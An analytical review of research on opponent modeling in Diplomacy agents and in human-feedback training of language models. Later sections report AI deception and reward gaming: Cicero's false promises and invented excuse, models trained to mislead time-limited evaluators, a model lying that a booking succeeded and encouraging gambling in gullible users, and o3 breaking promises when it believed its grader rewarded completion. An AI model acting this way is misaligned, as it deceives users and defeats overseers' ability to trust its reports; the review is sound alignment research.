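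Even a good result with people would not establish that the model had predicted their behavior. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) searched 113 works for experiments in which the system or the experimenter chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers scored a forecast of that response. Only two works met all three conditions in their main evaluation, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots. Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that met all three. Their sample doesn't cover the whole field, so such experiments may exist elsewhere.

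The requirement about choosing the action is easy to overlook. In recorded negotiations, people may make concessions when they already expect a deal. A model trained on those records can learn that deals follow concessions without learning whether a concession would win over a reluctant buyer. Jiang and Wang note that the human predictor in Carroll and colleagues' work predicted from the game state alone, so its accuracy did not show whether it could forecast a person's response to a particular move by the agent. To get a higher score from a reviewer, a model needs that kind of forecast, because it has to choose between versions of a report before the reviewer has read either.

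### Starting from human text

Self-play alone improved how Liao and colleagues' model performed with people, but it made the Hanabi agents almost unintelligible. This is most likely because the language model had already learned many human conventions. Suppose an agent in the corridor was trained on a lot of text about people who keep right, and it keeps right 90% of the time from the start. Its copy then does best by keeping right too, so self-play strengthens the human convention instead of producing a random one.

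Liao and colleagues offer related explanations, which they did not test. Pretraining text comes from many people, so a language model playing itself may behave somewhat like a varied population. Ten rounds may also have been too few for the model to develop its own conventions. They did fine-tune GPT-3.5 on 300 games between people. Without self-play, that model averaged 4.8 points against people when each player cared only about their own items, nearly the same as the 4.9 from self-play alone. Adding two rounds of self-play raised the average to 5.7.

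Training on human text makes the premise about people more plausible for language models than for agents trained from scratch. But whatever fits people may then come from the text rather than the games. Further training can also move a model away from this starting point, as the reversed claims in the zero-sum game show. Earlier researchers who trained much smaller language models on Deal or No Deal found that self-play could make the models' language unlike anything a person would say, so they mixed in training on human dialogues to prevent it. Meta's researchers faced the same problem in the board game Diplomacy, where an agent has to negotiate with people while competing against them.

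## Human data in Meta's Diplomacy agents

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Meta built several Diplomacy agents that differed mainly in how they used records of human games. One learned entirely by playing against itself, while the others combined reinforcement learning with human data. Four of these agents played against people in the same tournament, which provides the clearest comparison between what an agent learns about people from competition and what it learns from records of their play.

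### How the game works

Seven players each control a European power and start with three or four units on a map of 75 locations. Of these, 34 are supply centers, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit. A lone unit can't dislodge a lone defender, so a player usually needs support to advance, and the supporting unit may belong to someone else. Players therefore need allies, although only one can win outright.

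In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but their agreements are not binding. In the version without messages, players can signal only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbor's unit to show goodwill.

If a game ends in a draw, a common rule gives a player with $C_i$ supply centers a score of $C_i^2/\sum_j C_j^2$. The seven scores add up to 100%, so an even share is about 14.3%. One player's score can rise only if another's falls, but two players can both gain at the expense of the other five. With seven players rather than two, an equilibrium policy doesn't guarantee a good result against everyone, and it helps to know what neighboring players will do.

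### Learning without human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without messages, using self-play alone. On each turn, one neural network proposes plausible orders for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders and plays its part in that equilibrium. Training moves both networks toward the results of this calculation. Because a player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders, DORA also tries variations on good orders to find others that the first network did not propose.

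In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, this method produced superhuman play. But in the seven-player game, an agent built on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, and a single copy of DORA did badly against six agents built on human data. Bakhtin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria, like the two sides of the corridor, and that self-play may settle on one that people don't use.

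DORA was also poor at predicting people. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared agents' most likely orders with the orders people gave in recorded games, and DORA's matched 29.1% of the time. That is still far better than guessing, since a unit has 26 valid orders on average. Presumably some orders are so clearly sensible that any competent player would choose them, so an agent can predict part of what people do just by knowing the game.

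Another agent started with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play, with a restriction meant to keep it close to human conventions. Its most likely orders still matched people's only 37.8% of the time.

### A penalty for departing from human play

The method that Jacob and colleagues propose, piKL, keeps the human data in use while the agent plans. It starts with an anchor policy $\tau$, a network trained to imitate what people do in each position, which then stays fixed. Each player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_i$ to maximize

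$$U_i=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected reward given the other players' policies, $\pi_{-i}$. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the player acts exactly like the anchor, and it grows as the player favors actions that people rarely take. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

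Suppose the other players' behavior is fixed and action $a$ has expected reward $Q(a)$. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise $U_i$, so $Q(a)-\lambda\log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

For example, suppose people choose the first of two orders 90% of the time, but the second is worth one point more, so that $\tau=(0.9,0.1)$ and $Q=(0,1)$. The ratio of the second order's probability to the first's is $e^{1/\lambda}/9$. At $\lambda=10$, the player chooses the better order about 11% of the time, barely more often than people do. This rises to 23% at $\lambda=1$ and nearly 100% at $\lambda=0.1$. The two orders are equally likely when $\lambda$ is about 0.46.

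Orders that people very rarely choose remain rare unless the reward is large or $\lambda$ is tiny. If people chose the better order once in a million times, a player with $\lambda=0.1$ would choose it about 2% of the time.

In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what the other players do. The algorithm therefore repeatedly adjusts each player's policy to the others' simulated play so far, until the policies mostly stop changing.

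With a moderate penalty ($\lambda=0.1$), piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the anchor did, and it achieved 1.4 times the anchor's score when playing against six copies of the anchor. With a smaller penalty ($\lambda=0.001$), it scored higher and predicted human orders better than the same kind of planning without a penalty.

### Why the agent treats itself differently

The next agents model other players with a high $\lambda$ but play with a low one themselves. In the corridor game, for example, people keep right 90% of the time, so an agent does best by expecting that rate from others and always keeping right itself.

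If every player has $\lambda=0.1$, both keeping right is stable, but so is both keeping left, since each player would gain a full point by matching the other and would be penalized little for ignoring human habits. The agent could therefore plan for a convention that people don't use. If every player has $\lambda=1$, the only stable result is that each keeps right about 96% of the time, so the agent's forecast stays close to the convention that people already follow.

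The agent has no reason to copy the 4% of cases in which people don't keep right, though. If it expects the other player to keep right 96% of the time, its best choice is to always keep right, and a low $\lambda$ lets it do so. In Diplomacy, the same arrangement lets an agent expect typical human mistakes without making them.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called Diplodocus that uses this idea. Because people differ, Diplodocus replaces the single $\lambda$ with several values, treating each player as drawn from a population in which some stick closely to common habits and others play more for reward. It usually assumes values between 0.0001 and 0.1 for the players and chooses its own move using the lowest. On the first turn it uses a higher value, 0.01, so that its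 openings vary more and look more like human ones.

They also used the penalty in training. Diplodocus learned through self-play, as DORA did, but its networks were first trained on human games, and the penalty kept the simulated players close to a fixed anchor policy trained on about 46,000 online games. Its estimates of who is winning are therefore based on the game continuing in a fairly human way.

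### The tournament with people

In 2022, 62 people played 200 games of Diplomacy without messages. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The participants knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The organizers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play tied closely to human play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
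| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play tied more loosely to human play | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Reinforcement learning against imitated people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games, and adjust for opponents' strength and each player's starting country. The margins are one standard error. BRBot learned a best response to copies of the imitation network, which was trained only to play as people do.

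Diplodocus-High scored 4 points more than BRBot, but the difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the tournament can't show which is better. Bakhtin and colleagues say this, and add that the results don't prove Diplodocus better than the best people. The person ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points. The 14-point difference between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three times its standard error, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

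DORA's 13% is about an even share, so whatever it learned from self-play was enough for it to match a mixed group of people on average. It still scored well below the agents that had learned from human games.

Three expert players reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", and gave an example in which DORA kept expecting Russia not to attack. Another noted that DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. Both remarks fairly directly describe failures of opponent modeling. The experts sometimes disagreed, though, with one calling Diplodocus-Low "very weak" and another calling its play exceptional.

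### Starting near people and staying near them

DORA and Diplodocus differ in several ways, so the tournament alone doesn't show that the anchor explains their different results. Another agent, DNVI, helps isolate the anchor's effect. Like Diplodocus, it started from networks trained on human games, but it then learned through self-play with no penalty for departing from them.

Bakhtin and colleagues tracked how well each agent's policy predicted human moves in about 630 games held out from the imitation network's training. DNVI and DORA moved away from human play as they trained, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted human moves accurately. Self-play therefore gradually erased some of the human behavior DNVI had started with, and nothing in DNVI's reward favored recovering that behavior. Its simulated opponents were drifting in the same way, so a forecast based on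 real people would have become less useful in its training games.

In games against a varied pool of other AI agents, DNVI averaged 15% and DORA 13%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%, each with a standard error of 1 point. BRBot averaged 18%. Starting from human data seems to have helped little unless something also kept the agent close to that data. This comparison is more precise than the tournament but less fair, because five of the eight agents in the pool planned with the same anchored method as Diplodocus and may have made better partners for it.

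### Cicero's separate parts

The agents discussed so far played without talking. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022) described Cicero, which plays the full game with written negotiation. Some parts of the system learned from people and others from competition.

Cicero's messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained it on text from the internet, then trained it to imitate nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 human games. They did not reward the model for winning. Cicero gives the model an "intent", a list of planned moves for Cicero and the message's recipient, and the model writes a message that fits those moves.

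A planning module chooses those moves. It uses the board and each player's conversation with Cicero to predict what that player will do, using piKL with an anchor that takes the conversation into account. Cicero then picks a move that responds well to the predictions. Like Diplodocus, it uses a lower $\lambda$ when choosing its own move than when predicting those of others.

In one example, Cicero is fighting England and offers a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and begins moving its own armies away. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks first. Cicero estimates how people usually act after such a message, then considers whether breaking the agreement would benefit the sender, and it has no separate component for detecting lies.

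To compare possible moves, the planning module uses a value function, a network that estimates how well each player will do from a given position. The researchers trained this network through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. The self-play games contained no conversations because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Instead, the researchers relied on the moves in human games, which already reflect what the players had said to each other.

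Competitive training therefore taught Cicero which positions were worth reaching, while imitation taught it how people talk and gave it a starting point for predicting their moves. Cicero uses both to choose which move to request from another player. From the moves that player might plausibly make, it picks the one with the highest expected value for itself and writes a message around it. It also estimates how each draft message would change everyone's behavior, and discards drafts that would make its own planned move less valuable.

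Cicero compares several messages it could send to a person, predicts the person's response to each, and rejects those that would lower its score. This is close to the behavior that would worry a human reviewer with little time. But Cicero's designers wrote those steps into the program, and the people whose responses it predicted were other players in the game.

Cicero played 40 anonymous online games with 82 people, who did not know that a particular game included an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The researchers stress that Cicero's score was more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. But the seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so a higher score for Cicero also lowers its opponents' average. Cicero scored about 1.8 times an even share, which would be 14.3%.

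### Whether Cicero was honest

In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They did this mainly by basing each message on the move Cicero planned to make that turn. They also inferred the intents used for training from games in which players appeared to be telling the truth.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute the claim after reading the transcripts. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. In another case, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with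 its girlfriend.

These examples are hard to reconcile with any ordinary idea of honesty. Park and colleagues define deception by its effect, as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, so they don't need to establish what Cicero intended. But they go further and call the North Sea episode premeditated, because Cicero reassured England only after making its plan with Germany.

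Cicero's design makes premeditation less likely than the transcript suggests. It recalculated its plans every time it sent or received a message, and it evaluated conversation only by its effect on the current turn. It could not represent a plan to win England's trust now and use it later. The moves it listed for future turns came from a model that imitates people. Its intents could not express a conditional promise, such as defending England if somebody invaded, so the safeguard didn't cover the kind of promise that England received. A filter for messages that contradicted Cicero's plans caught only 65% of them in a small test.

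More likely, the language model wrote what people write in such situations. Diplomacy players make false promises, and people offer excuses about phone calls. The girlfriend story had nothing to do with any move Cicero was planning. If this explanation is right, the lie came from human data, and self-play contributed nothing to it.

Competition may have contributed elsewhere, through a filter that used the value function from self-play to remove messages that would hurt Cicero's position. Bakhtin and colleagues introduced it because messages based on real plans could reveal to a player that Cicero was about to attack. With the filter, Cicero could keep that player uninformed without writing a false sentence. An agent can do this and still be "largely honest", but a person would have good reason to resent it.

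### How it persuaded people

Park and colleagues picked out striking cases but did not estimate how often such cases occurred. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports figures from 24 new games between people and copies of Cicero. Before each negotiation, people wrote down the orders they intended to give. The researchers counted a message as successful persuasion if it suggested an order that was not in the recipient's original plan and the recipient then gave that order.

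By this measure, people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. An automatic detector flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people as broken commitments, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. Only about half of the detector's flags were correct, so these rates are unreliable, but Cicero's rate would still be lower if the detector made similar errors on both sets of messages.

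People nevertheless suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They knew that the games included a bot and became quite good at identifying it, so some of this suspicion may have been of bots in general. Such distrust would also have made Cicero less persuasive than in the original 40 games, where people had not been warned about a bot.

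Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. This is less impressive because each game had only two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the other places. Cicero held 99 of the 168 places across all the games, so if every place had been equally likely to win, it would have won about 14 games. It would have won 20 or more only about 1% of the time, so it probably did have an advantage. But it usually played among several copies of itself, and such games can favor whatever the copies have in common, as the games with six copies of DORA did.

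The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three could exchange messages and four could not. The most useful kind of messages gained a copy only 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, and the uncertainty range included zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 centers. Messages could matter more in games with people, since they may add little between copies that share networks. Still, Cicero seems to have won mainly by choosing good moves, and its influence on people was modest.

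### What competition added to the human data

These results may mean that the agents did not learn their model of people from competition. DORA played a very large number of games and still predicted human orders poorly. DNVI started with a fair model of people and moved away from it as it trained. The agents that kept predicting people well had an anchor policy that self-play could not change.

However, knowing which moves are good can slightly improve a forecast of someone who is trying to make good moves. In chess, Jacob and colleagues added planning to a network that imitates players rated around 1900, and its accuracy at predicting their moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. For players rated around 1100, who presumably plan less, the largest improvement was only 0.2 percentage points. The planning relied on values learned from human games, but Cicero's designers report a similar result for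 self-play, in which their anchored method modeled strong human players better than imitation alone. Competitive training can therefore slightly improve a model of people, at least those who share the goal that the agent trained on. A reviewer has different goals, and playing Diplomacy gives the agent no information about them.

Another reading is that the agents got their model of people from human data and then learned to use it through competition. The most direct evidence is BRBot, which was trained to beat imitations of people and then scored 23% against real people, about two standard errors above an even share. One expert thought that it succeeded mostly when its neighbors made severe mistakes, as one would expect from an agent trained against imitations that blunder. Skill at exploiting simulated people thus seems to have transferred to real people within the same game.

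The results for Diplodocus support the same conclusion. Bakhtin and colleagues found that anchored planning helped only slightly when the underlying networks had learned from human games alone, but helped greatly when the networks had also learned through anchored self-play. Human data and competitive training were more useful together than either was alone.

However, these scores mix two kinds of improvement. Anchored self-play could have taught Diplodocus to exploit what people tend to do, or to judge positions better, which would help against any opponent. To separate the two, researchers could keep its value network and replace the anchor it uses to predict people with one that imitates DORA. If its score against people fell sharply, its forecasts of people must have accounted for much of its success.

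I put more weight on the claim about where the model of human players came from than on the claim about how much competitive training used it. Pretraining, however, gives a language model the human data that DORA lacked.

 

### The penalty in language-model training

Developers often use the same formula when they train language models on human feedback, subtracting a multiple of the model's divergence from its starting version from the reward. Game researchers had used such penalties before piKL. Jacob and colleagues mention AlphaStar, a StarCraft agent whose training penalized departures from a policy learned from human games, to help it explore and keep its strategies diverse.

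When a language model trains through self-play, the penalty should discourage private conventions. In the bargaining game, for instance, it would have penalized the model for submitting the other player's items instead of its own, because the starting model rarely did so. To that extent, the starting model works like the anchor in Diplomacy.

The two methods treat the other player differently. Diplodocus uses its anchor to predict what people will do, then departs from it when choosing its own move. The penalty on a language model applies only to the model's own text. It may help preserve what the model knows about people, but it doesn't predict what the reviewer will do or choose a response to that prediction. The network would have to learn any such step during training.

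The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. If those are all poker hands, it restrains how the model talks about poker, but its report writing could still change without affecting the penalty.

Staying close to human text also doesn't rule out exploiting people, since the text contains many examples of it. Suppose the starting model would use a certain flattering phrase in one report out of a thousand, and the phrase raises the reviewer's score by one point. With $\lambda=0.1$, the formula that kept Diplodocus close to human play would increase the phrase's use to about 96% of reports.

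## The human evaluator as a player in the training game

The fourth premise of the argument for transfer is that a model will apply the skills it learned against opponents to its overseers. How likely this is depends partly on how closely evaluation resembles a game.

### Where the interests clash

In human-feedback training, the model moves by answering, and the evaluator moves by approving or rejecting the answer. Suppose the model scores a point for approval, and the evaluator scores a point when her verdict is correct. Each cell of the payoff table lists the model's points first.

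| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Wrong answer | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the answer is correct, the model and the evaluator both do best when the evaluator approves it. If it is wrong, only one of them can score, as in matching pennies. The game is therefore mixed-motive, and the players compete only over wrong answers.

Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the evaluator approves, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that she approves, known as her false positive rate. The model's approval rate is

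$$A=ct+(1-c)f$$

The model can raise $A$ by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. An extra percentage point of accuracy adds $t-f$ points of approval, and a point on $f$ adds $1-c$. Suppose half the answers are correct, and the evaluator approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A point of accuracy then adds 0.4 points of approval, and a point on $f$ adds 0.5. If $f$ rises to 70%, a point of accuracy adds only 0.1. So the more the model misleads the evaluator, the less it gains from accuracy, and it gains nothing from accuracy if the evaluator can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

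### An opponent who hardly moves

In other respects, an evaluator is not much like an opponent. An evaluator's goals are less settled than those of a poker player, who wants to win chips. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human ratings. When they removed the raters who answered most inconsistently, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. A model may predict raters like these better by learning how they react to wording than by working out their goals.

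The model also knows less about an evaluator than about an opponent. In Kuhn Poker, it sees every bet the other player makes. But as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a model in training usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators on average.

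A self-play opponent changes after every batch of games, but a reward model usually stays fixed during a training run, so a fixed policy can do as well against it as one that predicts how its evaluator will change. Developers do adapt, but more slowly. If they notice that a model has become too flattering, they can write new guidelines, collect new ratings and train again.

Many models are trained without a human evaluator. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, describes a human-feedback stage that used only the prompts, 75,815 of them, from a public dataset of human preferences. An openly available reward model supplied all the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that because human preference data is costly, researchers often ask an existing language model to judge answers instead. The textbook's sample instructions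 tell the judge not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names. A model in training could exploit any of these biases.

Within a single training run, the model usually faces a fixed scoring function, which isn't really a player. Skill at tracking a changing opponent would therefore have little use. The word "game" fits better over several rounds of training, when the developer can respond to what the model has learned.

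### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. True correctness, $R^*$, is what the developer wants, but establishing it can take several experts with no time limit. The human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$, comes from a person with limited time, who may take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. The training proxy, $R^{\text{train}}$, is a cheap automatic substitute for that rating, and the only one of the three the model is trained on.

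A model can exploit the proxy without fooling anyone. For example, one early summarization model scored well on an automatic measure with summaries that people could barely read. To mislead a person, the model must exploit a flaw that the proxy and the person share.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. On reading questions, the model chose between two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and a general one, which imitated the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

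The reward for programming problems was based on a pilot study in which evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The model therefore earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The full benchmark has about 34 tests per problem.

They then had 35 people judge reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators, who earned bonuses for correct verdicts, saw outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. On reading questions, a correct verdict paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50, so an evaluator convinced by a wrong answer earned $1.50 less.

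| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

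If about half of the reading answers were correct, the incentive to be accurate, $t-f$, equals one minus twice the error rate. With the task-specific reward, it fell from about 14 points to −17, meaning evaluators came to approve wrong answers more often than right ones. Some of this may come from the scoring, because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection. Still, further training on these evaluators' verdicts would have given the model little incentive to become more accurate.

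Laziness doesn't explain the errors, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

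The model may not have learned what evaluators check, because the researchers had already built that knowledge into the reward. They studied the evaluators, found that they relied on a few simple tests, and rewarded the model for passing simple tests. A program that passes simple tests will usually pass an evaluator's too, even if the model that wrote it contains no estimate of what the evaluator will do.

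Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded models for true correctness, and had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions for each task. The models became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than they had with the flawed rewards, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't account for the misleading answers. On reading questions, however, the control didn't reward the argument, and evaluators often chose "not sure" because they found the explanations unconvincing. Because the control removed the incentive to persuade along with the flaw in the reward, it doesn't show what training with a well-informed judge of arguments would have produced.

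### What the reward model never saw

This 2024 result has since met serious criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that, for reading-comprehension questions, the reward model scored each argument without access to the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified this shortened text as insufficient to determine the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases.

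A judge that can't see the passage has no way to favor correct answers, so $t$ and $f$ are about equal and accuracy adds almost no reward. The model can increase its reward only by arguing well for whichever answer it picks. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The slight decline in the original run must therefore have depended partly on the older model or the prompts.

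Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information, but they did not mention it in the original paper. For the reading questions, the criticism seems largely right. A developer would normally let a reward model see the text that an answer is about, so these results are weak evidence of how often ordinary human-feedback training misleads people. The criticism explains the control less well, because the model became more accurate when training rewarded correctness. If the control's passages were cut in the same way, the model must have learned from the few that still contained enough information to answer the question, or from clues in the answer options.

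The programming result depends less on missing information, because the reward came from running real tests. But about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. With only ten evaluators, the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Despite the criticism, the study supports one conclusion, that a model's skill at winning approval from an automatic scorer can carry over to people who miss the same information. The model learned to write arguments for a judge that couldn't see the passage, and those arguments also worked on human evaluators. The evaluators had the full passage but only three minutes, which is too little time to read 5,000 tokens carefully.

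### Users the model could tell apart

Annotators are mostly anonymous to the model, but users reveal a lot about themselves. To study the effects of using users' ratings as the reward, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in simulated conversations, where other language models played the users and rated the replies. They used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to imitate and the lowest-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.

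The model learned to claim that a ticket booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

In another setting, users discussed problems such as gambling or smoking with the model as if it were a therapist. Some users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged the habit. Others were described as independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating the rest appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change in this version of the model.

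Here the model does tailor its behavior to individual users' weaknesses. In one follow-up experiment, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles called them gullible.

This is odd if the model was reasoning about who could be manipulated, since "gullible" should be a much more useful clue than "likes red". Williams and colleagues suggest that the description may have made the model more careful with those users, so it tried harmful replies less often. The model's existing knowledge about gullible people seems, if anything, to have slowed the exploitation.

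In another experiment, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. This is closer to a poker player's opponent modeling, because the model had to use a person's earlier behavior to decide how to treat them. It was not very precise. With equal numbers of each kind, 79% of the users it harmed were susceptible. If the same rates applied when only 2% of users were susceptible, about 7% of those harmed would be. The researchers expect that the rates would change with the mix of users, since harmful replies would then be rewarded less often.

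All of these users were simulated, most of them by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model that was being trained. The model was therefore learning to please something close to a copy of itself playing a gullible person. The bargaining games showed that strategies that work on a copy may not work on people.

### Finding a weak spot without modeling a mind

A model can learn to exploit an evaluator's weaknesses without representing the evaluator. *AutoRule* (2025) describes earlier work in which rewarding a model only for the length of its answers led to performance comparable to that from a learned reward model. A model can learn to write longer answers without representing a reader.

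Suppose a model adds an invented statistic to its answer with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is one of its adjustable settings. Answers with the statistic earn $r_1$ on average and answers without it earn $r_0$. Training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward $J$, and the slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)(r_1-r_0)$$

If the statistic raises the score, $\theta$ goes up. The evaluator affects this update only through the difference between two average scores. The update is the same whether she likes statistics because they look authoritative, because she has no time to check them, or because her employer told her to look for them. After training, the network has a habit that suits her, but it need not contain any information about why it suits her.

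The favorite-color experiment fits the same account. A separate setting for each color would be enough. Training would raise the setting for red and lower the one for blue. A network with billions of settings could do something more elaborate, but it wouldn't need to in order to get the reward.

The difference matters when the evaluator changes. If the model has only learned a habit, a developer can remove its advantage by finding the evaluator's weak spot and correcting the scores, at least until the model learns to exploit another. If the model represents the evaluator, it may adjust as soon as it learns of the change.

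One way to tell the two apart is to describe an evaluator whom the model never encountered in training. Suppose a note attached to a report describes the reviewer as a statistician who looks up every figure, and in another copy of the task it describes a reviewer who usually skims and trusts numbers. A model that has merely learned to invent statistics will do so for both reviewers, while a model that estimates what its reviewer will do, and acts to get a high score, will invent them only for the one who skims.

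The test should count false claims rather than any change in the writing, because a helpful model would also write differently for a statistician. The note should describe the reviewer without asking for anything. Otherwise, the model might just be following instructions.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with automated graders. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that scores well through habit alone is therefore not reward-seeking.

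The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that implied opposite things about the grader. In one experiment, the first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents implied that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers completing the task. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Since their training was otherwise the same, a difference in behavior must come from the documents. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt partly because a capable model might recognize the test.

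They applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 as reinforcement learning went on. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning of this kind shifted the behavior of gpt-oss-120b toward the grader's supposed preferences by 33 points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

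A learned habit can't easily explain this, because the two copies had the same habits and differed only in what they had read about the grader. The late version used information about the grader when choosing how to act, even though the task did not present the grader as an opponent. This is the best evidence that a model may respond to its evaluator in the way the argument for transfer requires.

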